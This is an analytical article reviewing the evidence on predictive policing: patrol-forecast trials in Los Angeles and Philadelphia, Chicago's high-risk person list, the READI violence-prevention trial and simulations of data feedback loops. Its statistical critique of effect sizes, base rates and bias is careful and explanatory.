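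The paper reports that patrols using the algorithm's boxes reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, and that patrols using the analysts' boxes had no significant effect. It would be natural to conclude that crime was 7.4 percent lower on algorithm days than on analyst days, but that is not what the figure means. It comes from a regression, which fits a line through the data. For each day, the researchers set the number of crimes in the whole division against the minutes that officers had spent in the boxes:

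crimes = base rate for the division + slope × patrol minutes

They fitted one line relating crime to patrol time for algorithm days and another for analyst days. On algorithm days the slope was −0.000978, or about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At the average amount of patrol, this slope implies 4.3 fewer crimes per week in each division. The researchers divided 4.3 by 58.17, their estimate of weekly crime with no patrol in the boxes, and got 7.4 percent. The 7.4 percent reduction therefore compares an average algorithm day with a hypothetical day without patrol in the boxes.

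The trial randomized whose boxes officers received, but not how long they spent there. Officers went when they were free, and they probably had less free time on days with more crime. Busy days would then have more crime and fewer patrol minutes, so the line would slope downward even if the patrols prevented nothing. Mohler and colleagues report evidence that calls determined patrol time, since the lengths of the stops followed the pattern expected if officers stayed until the next call. Their equation also has no term for the season or the day of the week. Patrol time increased during the trial in two of the three divisions, so any unrelated decline in crime there would have looked like an effect of patrol. The bias could also run the other way, for instance if supervisors pushed officers to patrol the boxes when crime was rising.

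The random draw does support comparing crime on algorithm days with crime on analyst days. Mohler and colleagues do not report a test of that comparison, so the calculation below is not theirs, but it uses only counts from their paper.

| Division | Crimes on algorithm days | Per day | Crimes on analyst days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 346 in 62 days | 5.58 | 347 in 62 days | 5.60 |
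| North Hollywood | 611 in 70 days | 8.73 | 732 in 82 days | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 981 in 117 days | 8.38 | 986 in 117 days | 8.43 |

The Southwest figure for analyst days comes from the silent test, because the paper's table of field results leaves out shifts when the analyst drew fewer than twenty boxes. Across the three divisions, crime was about 1 percent lower on algorithm days than it would have been at the analyst-day rates. Given the number of crimes, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percent lower to 5 percent higher. That range assumes crimes happen independently, but they often come in bursts, so the real range is probably wider.

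The two regression lines are consistent with this. The slope on analyst days was about half as steep as the slope on algorithm days, but both estimates are imprecise. In units of one ten-thousandth, the slope was −9.78 on algorithm days (standard error 4.27) and −4.66 on analyst days (standard error 5.13). The difference is 5.12 (standard error 6.67), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than four times in ten. The algorithm slope was statistically significant and the analyst slope was not, but that does not show that they differ. The line for algorithm days also starts from a higher base rate in all three divisions, which cancels out most of its steeper fall.

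The algorithm may still have outperformed the analyst. If the two slopes were exactly right, switching from the analyst's boxes to the algorithm's would cut crime by about 4 percent, and the direct comparison cannot rule that out. One day's patrols might also have deterred crime the next day. The algorithm tended to pick the same boxes repeatedly, so its patrols could have reduced crime on the analyst days that followed, which would hide a real difference. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that a patrol's effect lasts only about two hours, but they suggest that future trials leave gaps between conditions or switch weekly.

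The small share of crime inside the boxes is another reason to doubt the 7.4 percent. In the silent test in Southwest, the algorithm's boxes held 4.7 percent of the division's crimes, so preventing all of them would have reduced the division's total by less than 5 percent. For the total to fall by 7.4 percent, crime would also have to fall substantially outside the boxes. That is possible, because hot spot patrols often reduce crime on surrounding streets, and the researchers argue that an offender who sees a police car may avoid committing crimes for hours.

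They also point out that the boxes' share of crime fell from 4.7 to 3.9 percent when officers patrolled them, while the analyst's boxes stayed at about 2 percent. That is a fall from 46 crimes to 38 over the same number of days, which could easily be chance. A 7.4 percent reduction in Southwest would mean nearly 80 fewer crimes over those days, about ten times the drop inside the boxes.

Mohler and colleagues have a reasonable case for their interpretation. In the silent tests, the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did, and its slope was 2.1 times as steep, as one would expect if better-placed patrols prevented more crime. From the slopes, they projected that the whole Los Angeles force would save $17.3 million a year by patrolling the algorithm's boxes and $8.2 million by patrolling the analysts', both compared with no patrol in the boxes. About half of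 the algorithm's projected savings would therefore come from patrolling boxes of either kind, and the rest depends on a difference between slopes that the data cannot confirm.

Five of the paper's seven authors had founded or advised PredPol, which gave them a commercial interest in the result. That is not evidence of bad faith, and they published the counts that make the check above possible. But for the abstract they chose a comparison that did not rely on the random assignment, and it was much more favourable to the product than the one that did. An evaluator with no stake in PredPol might have made the same choice, but a police chief reading the abstract had no way to tell. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later studied whether predictive policing led to racially biased arrests, not whether it reduced crime.

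### Three ways to respond to a forecast in Philadelphia

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) assumed that forecasts work better than chance and asked what police should do with them. The software they used, HunchLab, combined past crimes with information such as household income, zoning and the locations of bus stops and schools. For every eight-hour shift, it picked three 500-by-500-foot squares in each district. None of the researchers had invested in the companies that owned the software.

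The researchers grouped similar districts and randomly assigned five to each of four conditions. In the control districts, officers had no access to the software. In the "awareness" districts, officers heard about the squares at roll call and paid them extra attention when they could. In the other two groups, officers also heard about the squares, and the district assigned a dedicated car to patrol them. One group used a marked police car, and the other used an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes. The property crime phase covered 90 daytime shifts in the summer of 2015. The researchers then randomly reassigned the districts for a violent crime phase, which covered 92 evening shifts from November to January.

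A 500-foot square in Philadelphia is little more than a city block, and many of the streets are one-way, so officers could not patrol a square without driving through the streets around it. The researchers therefore counted crimes in the three squares and all the squares touching them.

With a marked car, property crime in those areas was 31 percent lower than in the control districts, but the data are compatible with anything from 73 percent fewer crimes to 78 percent more. The paper's p-value of 0.21 is labeled two-tailed but matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same estimate would give about 0.4, so chance alone would produce a gap this large in about four trials out of ten. Property crime was 11 percent higher in the awareness districts and 13 percent higher in those with unmarked cars, and these differences could also easily be due to chance.

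The estimates are uncertain because the counts were small. Police recorded 68 property crimes in the counted areas of the five control districts over the 90 shifts, an average of about 14 per district, with a range of 8 to 22. A 31 percent fall from that average is about four crimes per district in three months, much less than the differences between control districts. Violent crime was rarer still, with 24 incidents in the same areas. Compared with the control districts, it was 56 percent higher where officers were only told about the squares, 24 percent higher with marked cars and 4 percent higher with unmarked cars. None of these increases was significant, and Ratcliffe and colleagues could find no theoretical reason for them.

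Taylor and Ratcliffe analysed the forecast squares without their neighbours. At least one property crime occurred in the squares on 3.3 percent of days in the control districts and 1.3 percent in the marked-car districts. The rate was 60 percent lower with marked cars, but the difference was between about 15 days and 6, out of 450 in each group. They estimated the trial's chance of detecting even a fall of that size at 0.14 by a standard formula and 0.25 by simulation. The number of days added little power because the trial randomly assigned whole districts, so the comparison was between two groups of five districts.

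Ratcliffe and colleagues warn against judging the results by statistical significance alone. They argue that the usual reasoning about samples does not apply because their data covered every recorded crime in the areas. A full count does show that the marked-car districts had fewer recorded crimes, but not that the cars were the reason. Districts differ from one another and from one summer to the next, and with only five in each group, random assignment can easily put the quieter ones together. Ratcliffe and colleagues themselves describe the evidence for marked cars as modest.

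Some evidence suggests that marked cars helped. During the eight hours after the patrols ended, the chance of a property crime in a marked-car district's area was 40 percent lower than in the control districts, although this difference too was not statistically significant. If the result is real, offenders did not simply wait for the car to leave. Ratcliffe and colleagues also cite interviews in which more than 130 offenders imagined seeing two police cars pass within a short time. In response, 63 percent said they would commit their crime at another time or place, and 23 percent said they would give up for the day.

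If most offenders move elsewhere, crime could fall near the squares but rise in other areas. Taylor and Ratcliffe plotted weekly property crime for whole districts and found that it fell below the expected range during the trial only in the marked-car districts. The drop began before the patrols did, which they attribute partly to their smoothing method, and they present the graph as suggestive rather than as proof.

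The police did not follow the plan perfectly, though they came closer than the police in Shreveport. Observers rode in the dedicated cars on 101 shifts. In an eight-hour shift, there were fewer than four hours when at least half of the observed cars were in the target areas. Some officers had to leave after making arrests, and some cars broke down. The researchers counted crimes over the whole shift, so their result is close to an intention-to-treat comparison and shows what a force could expect from the programme in practice.

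Even if the 31 percent figure were certain, it would not show that the forecasts were useful, because no district had a dedicated marked car without a forecast. A commander might have done just as well by sending the same car to the district's busiest corners. But the trial's rules made the forecasts less accurate. The software had to name three squares in every district, however quiet, and it varied its choices slightly at random because officers in another city had found it boring to return to the same places.

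### What the systematic reviews count as success

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes, describes the Philadelphia results differently from the original paper. It reports a statistically significant 46 percent fall in property crime with marked cars. Ratcliffe and colleagues give 46 percent only for the eight hours after the patrols, and say that neither this nor the 31 percent fall during the patrols was significant. CrimeSolutions also describes the increases in violent crime as significant, which the paper does not. The website rates the programme "Ineffective", meaning that it is unlikely to achieve its goals, but the trial had too little statistical power to support either that conclusion or the claim that the programme worked. The same website rates hot spot policing "Effective" for crime overall, although both approaches send officers to small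 places with a history of crime.

*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 161 studies and found only six field tests, not all of them randomized. It included only studies that combined several kinds of data, so it left out models that used police crime records alone, including the one in the Los Angeles trial. The review is therefore better evidence about prediction that uses many data sources than about the software that most American forces bought.

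The reviewers found that five of the six field tests showed some success, but the details make that total less impressive. One of the five is the Philadelphia trial, whose 31 percent fall the review also calls significant. Another is a traffic safety programme in Nashville that had no control group. A third is a 2008 trial in Lowell, Massachusetts, where researchers randomly assigned half of 34 hot spots to receive policing designed for each place. Calls to police fell by 19.8 percent, but the trial tested hot spot policing rather than forecasting software.

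Of the five studies, the one in Indianapolis gives the most support to the idea that richer data helps. Researchers ranked places by total harm, combining crimes, drug overdoses and estimates of what crimes cost, and police patrolled the worst ones. Violent crime fell significantly in those places, with no sign that it had moved elsewhere. Patrols in hot spots chosen mainly by violent crime had no significant effect. As in Los Angeles, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the two methods differ.

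The remaining success, the only one of the six from outside the United States, was in Cardiff, Wales, where officials combined hospital, police and population data to decide where to send officers and how to use street cameras. Serious injuries from violence fell in comparison with similar British cities, while less serious injuries rose. That could mean that police were stepping in before fights became dangerous, or that they were recording more minor incidents. The project mainly used hospital data to find violence that police records miss, so it provides little evidence on whether an algorithm improves on a crime map.

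Evidence from other countries is otherwise thin. The Kent trial tested only accuracy. Dutch and French officials have told the public that their systems put officers where they are most needed, but the review contains no field test from either country. It searched only for work in English, so it could have missed tests published in other languages. *Predictive Policing*, an earlier, broader review by Meijer and Wessels (2019), found little empirical support for the claimed benefits, since some studies reported a fall in crime and others found no effect. It found no empirical evidence for the claimed drawbacks either, and Meijer and Wessels called for independent tests of both.

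Studies that use old data report much more favourable results than field trials, where benefits are hard to find. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* reviewed 161 studies, of which 134 tested a forecasting model's accuracy on past crimes, and 130 of those reported favourable results. The reviewers suspect publication bias, meaning that researchers are more likely to submit, and journals to print, studies of models that work. Field trials are less vulnerable to this bias because they are expensive and public, and so harder to leave unpublished.

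Risk terrain modelling scores places by their features, which suggests responses other than patrol. If an empty building attracts burglars, the city can board it up. In all three trials, the response was to send police, so none tested whether changing a place would work better than patrolling it. HunchLab used risk terrain features in Philadelphia, but the log files that recorded how much each feature had influenced the forecasts were no longer available after the company sold the software. Shreveport's analysts also drew risk terrain maps, but the maps that officers used in the trial came from the department's own regression model.

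Research on patrol gives police a reason to concentrate their officers whether or not they use forecasting software. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (2024), a statistical summary of earlier studies, concluded that patrols prevent more crime the more closely they target particular places and times. It recommends combining hot spot units with general patrols that use data on where crime is concentrated. Shreveport's control districts already did something similar with maps of recent crimes, and the forecast districts did not do detectably better.

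## Do lists of high-risk people prevent violence?

A list of high-risk people prevents violence only if someone acts on it in a way that changes what those people do or what happens to them. Chicago's Strategic Subjects List is the most closely studied example. People on its first version had more recorded contact with police afterwards, but there is no clear sign that fewer of them became victims of gun violence. The evidence is better for programmes that offered high-risk people a job, therapy or other help, although the one large randomized trial showed no significant effect on its main measure.

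### How Chicago chose 426 people

The Chicago Police Department built the list with the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated version 1.0, which went to district commanders in March 2013. Later versions worked differently, and the city eventually dropped the list.

Version 1.0 estimated a person's chance of becoming a homicide victim. It drew on research showing that victims tend to have ties to other victims. Police records do not show friendships, so the model treated two people as linked if officers had arrested them together (a co-arrest). Suppose officers arrested Adam and Ben together for selling drugs, and Ben was later shot and killed. Adam has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If officers also arrested Carl with Adam, but never with Ben, Carl has a second-degree link.

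The model counted each person's links over the past five years and gave recent ones more weight. Those two counts were its only inputs, so a person with no history of violence could score highly. The formula was quadratic, so each extra link added more to the score than the one before. For people with many links, it estimated risks thousands of times that of the general public. Saunders and colleagues think these estimates resulted more from the shape of the curve than from real danger. The highest possible score was "500+".

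The plan was to give each of the city's 22 police districts its 20 highest scorers, plus everyone who scored 500 or more, for a total of at least 440 names. But staff at a central operations unit reviewed the scores alongside police intelligence and changed some of the names, and the final list had 426. The average person on it was about 23 and had 19 previous arrests, one first-degree link and seven second-degree links. Almost all were men, and 77 percent were Black.

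### A comparison group without a lottery

The cleanest test would have been to choose at random which high scorers went on the list. Saunders and colleagues say only that the department introduced the programme across the whole city and "was not willing to randomize high-risk subjects". Although a police chief might well be reluctant to leave someone in danger off a list by chance, the department was already leaving some high scorers off at its own discretion, so a lottery among all the high scorers need not have made the list any shorter.

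Those omissions gave the researchers people to compare with those on the list. They started with 17,754 people who were not on it but had at least one link to a homicide victim. Most were at much lower risk, with an average score of 30, compared with 269 for listed people. A direct comparison would have made the list look harmful because its members were already in more danger.

The study dealt with this through propensity score matching, which makes the comparison group resemble the people on the list. It first estimated each person's chance of landing on the list, given their age, race, arrests, links and score. Unlisted people then counted more in the comparison the more they resembled the people on the list. An unlisted person with an estimated chance p had a weight of p/(1 − p), so a 50 percent chance gave a weight of 1 and a 1 percent chance a weight of about 0.01.

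Weighting raised the unlisted people's average number of previous arrests from 11 to 18, close to the average of 19 for people on the list. But the 17,754 unlisted people then provided only as much information as 273 would have without weighting.

The weighted group still had lower scores than the list, 209 against 269, and the researchers made a further statistical adjustment for the difference. They could not adjust for the intelligence that police staff had used to add and remove names. If staff added people whom detectives already suspected of shootings, those people would have been more likely to be arrested for a shooting even without the list.

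### More contact, no clear protection

The table compares people on the list with the matched group over the following year. A figure of 1 means no difference, and the ranges are based on the standard errors in the paper. A contact card is an officer's record of an encounter, whether or not it ends in arrest.

| Outcome | Odds for people on the list, relative to the matched group | Range the data allow |
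|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.71 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| At least one contact card | 1.48 | 1.11 to 1.98 |

Saunders and colleagues conclude that being on the list did not make people more or less likely to become victims. Their estimates are compatible with that conclusion but too imprecise to establish it. The odds of being a shooting victim could have been 63 percent lower or 75 percent higher for people on the list. As in the patrol trials, the study could have missed a real benefit.

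The increase in police contact is clearer, though smaller than the paper's wording suggests. The odds of having a contact card were 50 percent higher for people on the list, which the paper describes as being 50 percent more likely to have one. Since 77 percent of them had a card, the figure for the matched comparison group was probably about 69 percent. Some of the gap may come from officers filling in more cards for people their commanders had told them to look out for.

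The result for shooting arrests is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. It was also the only significant result among five measures of gun violence, which makes a chance finding more likely. The date of the shooting was on file for only five of the nine, and one of those shootings happened before the list existed.

The police said there were extra arrests because officers searched the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues find this plausible, partly because the additional street contact explained almost none of the increase. But arrests would also be higher if staff had put suspected shooters on the list in the first place. If the police are right, officers were using a forecast of who would become a victim as a list of suspects. The researchers saw no sign that the list had provoked shootings, but could not rule it out.

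Homicides across the city fell after the list came out, by 3.9 a month more than the earlier trend and the time of year would predict. To test whether the list was responsible, the researchers reran the analysis with false starting dates. A start in October 2012, months before the list existed, gave a fall of 4.2 a month, and a start in February 2013 gave 6.3. The drop had therefore begun before the list existed. Its size also makes the list an unlikely cause. A fall of 3.9 a month is about 47 a year, so for the list to have caused it, more than one in ten of the 426 people on it would have had to be on course to kill or be killed each year.

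Most of the police did very little with the list. Commanders received no specific instructions on how to use it. The researchers observed 48 presentations at the meetings where senior officers hold commanders to account for crime in their districts, and in more than two thirds of the presentations nobody mentioned the list. Interviews in all 22 districts suggested that officers usually responded by visiting people on the list at home or talking to them if they happened to see them. Saunders and colleagues doubted whether this counted as a prevention strategy. The result is therefore mainly evidence of implementation failure, and only weak evidence about what a well-planned response would have done.

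### What a 0.7 percent risk means for false alarms

In the year after the list came out, 405 people died by homicide in Chicago, and three of them were on it.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share who became victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.70% |
| Linked to an earlier victim, not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Other people with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
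| No arrest record | About 2 million | 85 | Under 0.005% |

A person on Chicago's list was about 47 times as likely to die by homicide as the average resident. Saunders and colleagues report 233 times, but they compare people on the list with residents who had no criminal record. Of the 426 people on the list, 423 did not become homicide victims, so there were 141 false alarms for each correct warning. When an event is very rare, a risk many times higher than average can still be small, which is known as the base-rate problem.

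Expanding the list to everyone linked to an earlier victim would have covered 67 of the 405 deaths, or 17 percent, but the list would have grown to more than 18,000 people, with about 270 false alarms per victim. The original list looks more accurate if a correct prediction means that the person either became a shooting victim or was arrested for a shooting. By that definition it was right about 29 people, or 6.8 percent, with about 14 false alarms for each.

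A forecast can be accurate even if few of its warnings come true. If a model gives each of 426 people a 0.7 percent chance of dying and three of them die, the forecast was right. Problems arise when police treat each person as though the predicted event will happen, and the harm depends on how they respond. A man who would never have been shot loses nothing if someone offers him a job, although the money might have done more good elsewhere. But he is harmed if officers repeatedly stop him or keep visiting his home. Sheriff's deputies in Pasco County, Florida, made repeated home visits to people on a similar list. Saunders and colleagues also regard false alarms as a minor problem when the response is harmless and inexpensive, and a huge one when it is invasive.

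The criminologist Richard Berk has argued that wrongly flagging someone probably does less harm than missing a future killer. That is often true, but it assumes that flagging the killer would prevent the killing. If the response to a flag does not work, the death happens whether or not the killer's name is on the list, and the false alarms do harm with no benefit. In Chicago, nobody had shown that the response worked.

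The first list also did not separate people likely to be attacked from people likely to attack someone. Someone with a gambling debt and violent friends needs different treatment from someone who is planning a shooting, but commanders received both labeled as "persons of interest". The developers later added each person's risk factors to the list and reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a newer version became involved in gun violence within 18 months.

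### Police programmes aimed at known offenders

Los Angeles tried a more active approach in Operation LASER, which began in the Newton division in 2011. Analysts scored people with the points system described earlier and produced bulletins for officers on the "chronic offenders". According to the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, a database that sorts policing studies by their rigour and results, the bulletins listed a person's description, tattoos, gang affiliation, past crimes, parole status and the places where police had stopped them. At the same time, the division sent extra foot, bicycle and car patrols to the areas with the most gun crime and used street cameras more.

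Uchida, Swatt and colleagues (2012) reported in *Los Angeles, California Smart Policing Initiative* that homicides in Newton fell by 22.6 percent a month after LASER began. Serious violent crimes fell by an average of 5.4 a month, and the areas without the programme did not have the same reductions. The analysis compared Newton with 18 other divisions from January 2006 to June 2012, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the federal agency that published the results.

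As with Atlanta's trial of PredPol, something else could explain the difference, such as the end of a gang feud in Newton. The team chose Newton after comparing gun crime across divisions, so crime there may have been due to fall anyway. The people who ran the project also evaluated it.

The results also cannot separate the effect of the bulletins from that of the patrols, because both started together. *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (Uchida and Swatt, 2013), a later study, examined smaller areas within the divisions over the first ten months. The Matrix rates the offender component on its own as "No evidence of effect". It gives the Chicago list the same rating and considers the Chicago study the more rigorous of the two.

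The LASER score also did a poor job of ranking people. Workshop slides on the Arizona State University website report arrests among the first 125 people on the list. By June 2012, police had arrested 68 percent of the 88 who scored 15 points or more, and 73 percent of the 37 with lower scores. The gap is small enough to be chance, and the figures cannot show whether the list as a whole picked out the right people, because they cover only people on it. But the bulletins encouraged officers to look for high scorers, which should have raised their arrest rate, and it was still no higher than that of the lower scorers.

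Focused deterrence has a better record. Police, prosecutors and community workers identify the people or gangs behind much of an area's violence, warn them that further shootings will bring a swift response, and offer help to those who want to stop. In a 2012 meta-analysis, which Saunders and colleagues summarise, Anthony Braga and David Weisburd judged the approach promising for reducing crime and violence. The studies offer little support for algorithms, however, because police and community members chose the people by hand. Nearly all the studies also measured crime across a whole area, not what happened to the people who were warned.

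The effect may also depend on how much work follows the warning. A summary of federally funded policing projects by the research organisation CNA describes a focused deterrence study whose results seemed to depend on how much time officers spent on case management. Only one of Chicago's 22 districts tried anything similar with the list. A commander or deputy there visited people at home with someone from a non-profit that arranges services for former offenders. Fewer than 5 percent of the people on the list lived there, too few to affect the Chicago results.

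### Forecasting shooting victims

Forecasts have improved since 2013. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on about 20 years of Chicago police records, with 1,411 pieces of information about each person, including past arrests, past injuries and the histories of people involved in the same incidents. The researchers then tested it on a later period that was not in the training data, using it to rank 327,181 people by their risk of being shot in the 18 months from April 2018.

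Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6 percent) became shooting victims, so there were about five false alarms for each correct warning. Their rate was 106 times that of the average Chicagoan. The comparison with the 2013 list is rough because the newer model forecast all shootings, not only deaths, over a longer period and in years when Chicago had more gun violence.

The researchers predicted who would be shot, not who would shoot. In the early 2010s, fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest, so a model trained on arrests would partly predict whom police tend to catch. Doctors in Illinois must report gunshot wounds, so the count of victims is nearly complete. Black people are heavily overrepresented in police records, but the average risk the model predicted for the Black residents it ranked matched the share who later became victims. The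 model slightly overestimated the risk for the Hispanic residents with the highest scores.

Heller and colleagues calculate that a programme that halved the risk of being shot for the 500 people with the highest predicted risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person, using an estimate that each shooting costs society $2.3 million. The same programme would be worth about $1,800 per person for people picked at random from the city. The forecast therefore makes it reasonable to spend heavily on a few people. But the top 500 accounted for only 2 percent of the city's 4,244 shooting victims, so halving their risk would have prevented only about 1 percent of shootings.

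The model could not score a third of the victims because they had too little recent contact with police. A list of the 4,244 people at highest risk would have included 486 victims but almost no women, so it would have missed nearly everyone shot by a partner. A simpler linear model with ten inputs would have found 419 victims, so a city that wants to target services could get most of the benefit without the more complicated model.

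Heller and colleagues argue against giving such predictions to police for enforcement. The model identifies likely victims, and the data don't show that it would also identify likely shooters. A prediction is also unlikely to meet the legal standard for stopping someone, and the stops would harm the people the model is wrong about.

### Jobs and therapy for men at the highest risk

A related model helped choose men for the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI), which ran in five of Chicago's most violent neighbourhoods. It offered men 18 months of paid work, mostly outdoor jobs at first, and group cognitive behavioural therapy, in which they practised noticing the thoughts that lead to a fight and responding differently. The organisers gave community groups the names of men the model had picked, and shared nothing about them with the police.

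Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, 2023) randomly assigned 2,456 men either to be offered a place in the programme or to a control group. The model, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods, and staff working with people leaving jail or prison had each identified some of the men. The control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimizations per 100 men over the next 20 months, 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. The programme had clearly reached people in great danger, and 55 percent of those offered a place took it up.

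The trial's main measure was an average of three outcomes: becoming a victim of a shooting or homicide, arrest for a shooting or homicide, and arrest for other serious violence. READI had no significant effect on this average. Men who took part had 65 percent fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, or 2.2 fewer per 100 men. That difference was just statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers adjusted for testing three outcomes (p = 0.13). Participants also had 12 percent fewer victimizations and 11 percent more arrests for other serious violence, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

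The 65 percent figure, the trial's most quoted result, calls for some caution. The original analysis plan put arrests for shootings and for other violence in one category, and the researchers separated them after seeing how much gun violence the men faced. They disclosed this and had a good reason, since READI was meant to prevent shootings.

The READI evaluation also weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society. By this measure, the program saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant and cost about $52,000. The reduction in the social cost of crime was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Shootings and homicides dominate the calculation because their estimated costs are so high. The higher savings figure also multiplies each arrest to allow for unsolved crimes. If police make an arrest in one non-fatal shooting in 20, as they did in Chicago in 2016, each arrest counts as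 20 shootings. A few more or fewer arrests could therefore change the total considerably.

READI's funders and researchers describe the results differently. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)* reports no statistically significant effect on serious violent crime overall. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also reports the null result, but states that evaluations of READI and similar programmes "have demonstrated the efficacy of such interventions". The trial supports the more modest claim that READI probably reduced shootings by the men who took part, which a second trial should check. The researchers planned a follow-up at 40 months, but the UChicago Crime Lab's *Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) Chicago* page does not yet list one.

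Grewal and colleagues interviewed participants to find out why the programme might work. Of the 106 people they interviewed in 2022, 78 came from North Lawndale, the only one of the trial's three sites where the estimate pointed towards more violence. The interviews are useful for understanding the men's lives, but they are weak evidence of what caused a reduction at the other two sites.

Other outreach programmes show a similar pattern, with more change in arrests than in victimization. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* (2026) cites a Chicago study in which participation was not associated with a lower risk of being shot, but people who finished the programme were 73 percent less likely to be arrested for a violent crime. People who finish a programme are usually more motivated than those who drop out, so some of that difference would probably have appeared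 without the programme. The pattern still makes sense, because participants can decide not to shoot but cannot fully control whether others shoot at them.

### Whether the score or the response makes the difference

READI comes closest to separating the two, because a random draw decided who got the offer within each group of men. A score alone was a poor guide to who would benefit. The men the model picked showed no significant improvement on any of the three measures, but only 37 percent of them started the programme, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Outreach workers could not find many of them, and some they did find did not trust the offer.

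Among men referred by outreach workers, 78 percent started the program. Those who took part had 79 percent fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, a statistically significant difference after adjustment for multiple tests. They also had 43 percent fewer victimizations, which was borderline significant after the same adjustment. The workers had looked for men who seemed ready to change, which may partly explain why a higher share of them started.

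The reduction came almost entirely from the minority of the outreach workers' referrals who also had above-average scores on the model. Men with equally high scores who were picked only by the model did not show a similar fall. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms choose better together, but they call the analysis exploratory because the groups were small. Only 35 of the outreach workers' referrals had already entered the trial through the model, so a programme that used only one method would have missed most of the men the other found.

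The rest of the evidence also suggests that the response matters more than the score. Chicago's police had a score but almost no plan for using it, and the list had no clear benefit. Focused deterrence has reduced violence using names that police and community workers chose by hand. A score can still help decide who gets an expensive service when there are too few places, as it did in READI.

Police might get better results from a list if they had a clear plan, trained staff and services to offer. No study described here randomly assigned extra police attention to people on a list. The case against using lists for surveillance rests instead on the number of false alarms, the lack of proven benefit and the burden on the people listed.

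## Do the systems send police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate?

A model that learns only from crimes that officers discover can easily create a feedback loop, in which patrols produce the records used for the next forecasts. The loop is much weaker for burglary, robbery and car theft, which victims usually report and which the commercial software mostly forecast. But victims in some neighbourhoods report more than victims in others, which can skew a forecast map even without a loop. There is little evidence from real patrols, but a study of one American city found that patrols mostly reduced the number of records that feed the forecasts.

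### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known demonstration of the problem is a simulation in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published aftershock model on drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. To estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid, they combined a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents matching the city's real make-up.

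Estimated drug use varied little across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the model for each day of 2011, it mostly flagged the squares where police had already recorded the most drug crime. Patrols that followed it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

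The forecasts in that simulation did not change the crime records, so there was no feedback loop. To add one, Lum and Isaac ran the simulation again and assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime in every square the model sent them to. Those extra crimes went into the data for the following days. Over the year, the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares exceeded the rate elsewhere by a growing margin.

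Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where drug users live is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. The remaining third or so involved selling, and dealers may gather on a few streets, so some of the 200-fold gap may be real. Lum added that the second result does not depend on the map of drug users, since extra discoveries in the targeted squares would push the next forecast towards them whatever the true pattern was.

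The simulation's results depend on its assumptions. One of them, that drug records follow police attention, has good support. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes how New York's arrests for having marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police adopted a policy of enforcing minor offences. Marijuana use is unlikely to have risen 21-fold in nine years. The assumption that patrols add 20 percent to recorded crime is a guess, and it leaves out the possibility that patrols prevent crime, as they are meant to.

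### One officer and two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple probability model to work out where such a loop leads. A police station has one officer and two districts, A and B. Its past records are represented by balls in an urn, red for each crime recorded in A and black for each crime recorded in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other district add no balls that day.

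Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, so the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of days in either one, but the urn starts with six red balls and four black. Over the next 100 days the officer will spend about 60 days in A and 40 in B, and find about six crimes in A and four in B. The urn will then hold about 12 red balls and 8 black. The records will still show 60 percent of the crime in A, and twice as many records will support that wrong figure.

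Luck matters too, because early discoveries change where the officer goes next. Ensign and colleagues show that when the true rates are equal, A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If A starts with six balls and B with four, A's final share has a 95 percent chance of falling between 30 and 86 percent, and B has about a one in four chance of ending up with most of the patrols. With 600 and 400, the range is only 57 to 63 percent. A police force with many past crime records therefore stays close to the split it started with, whether or not that split was right.

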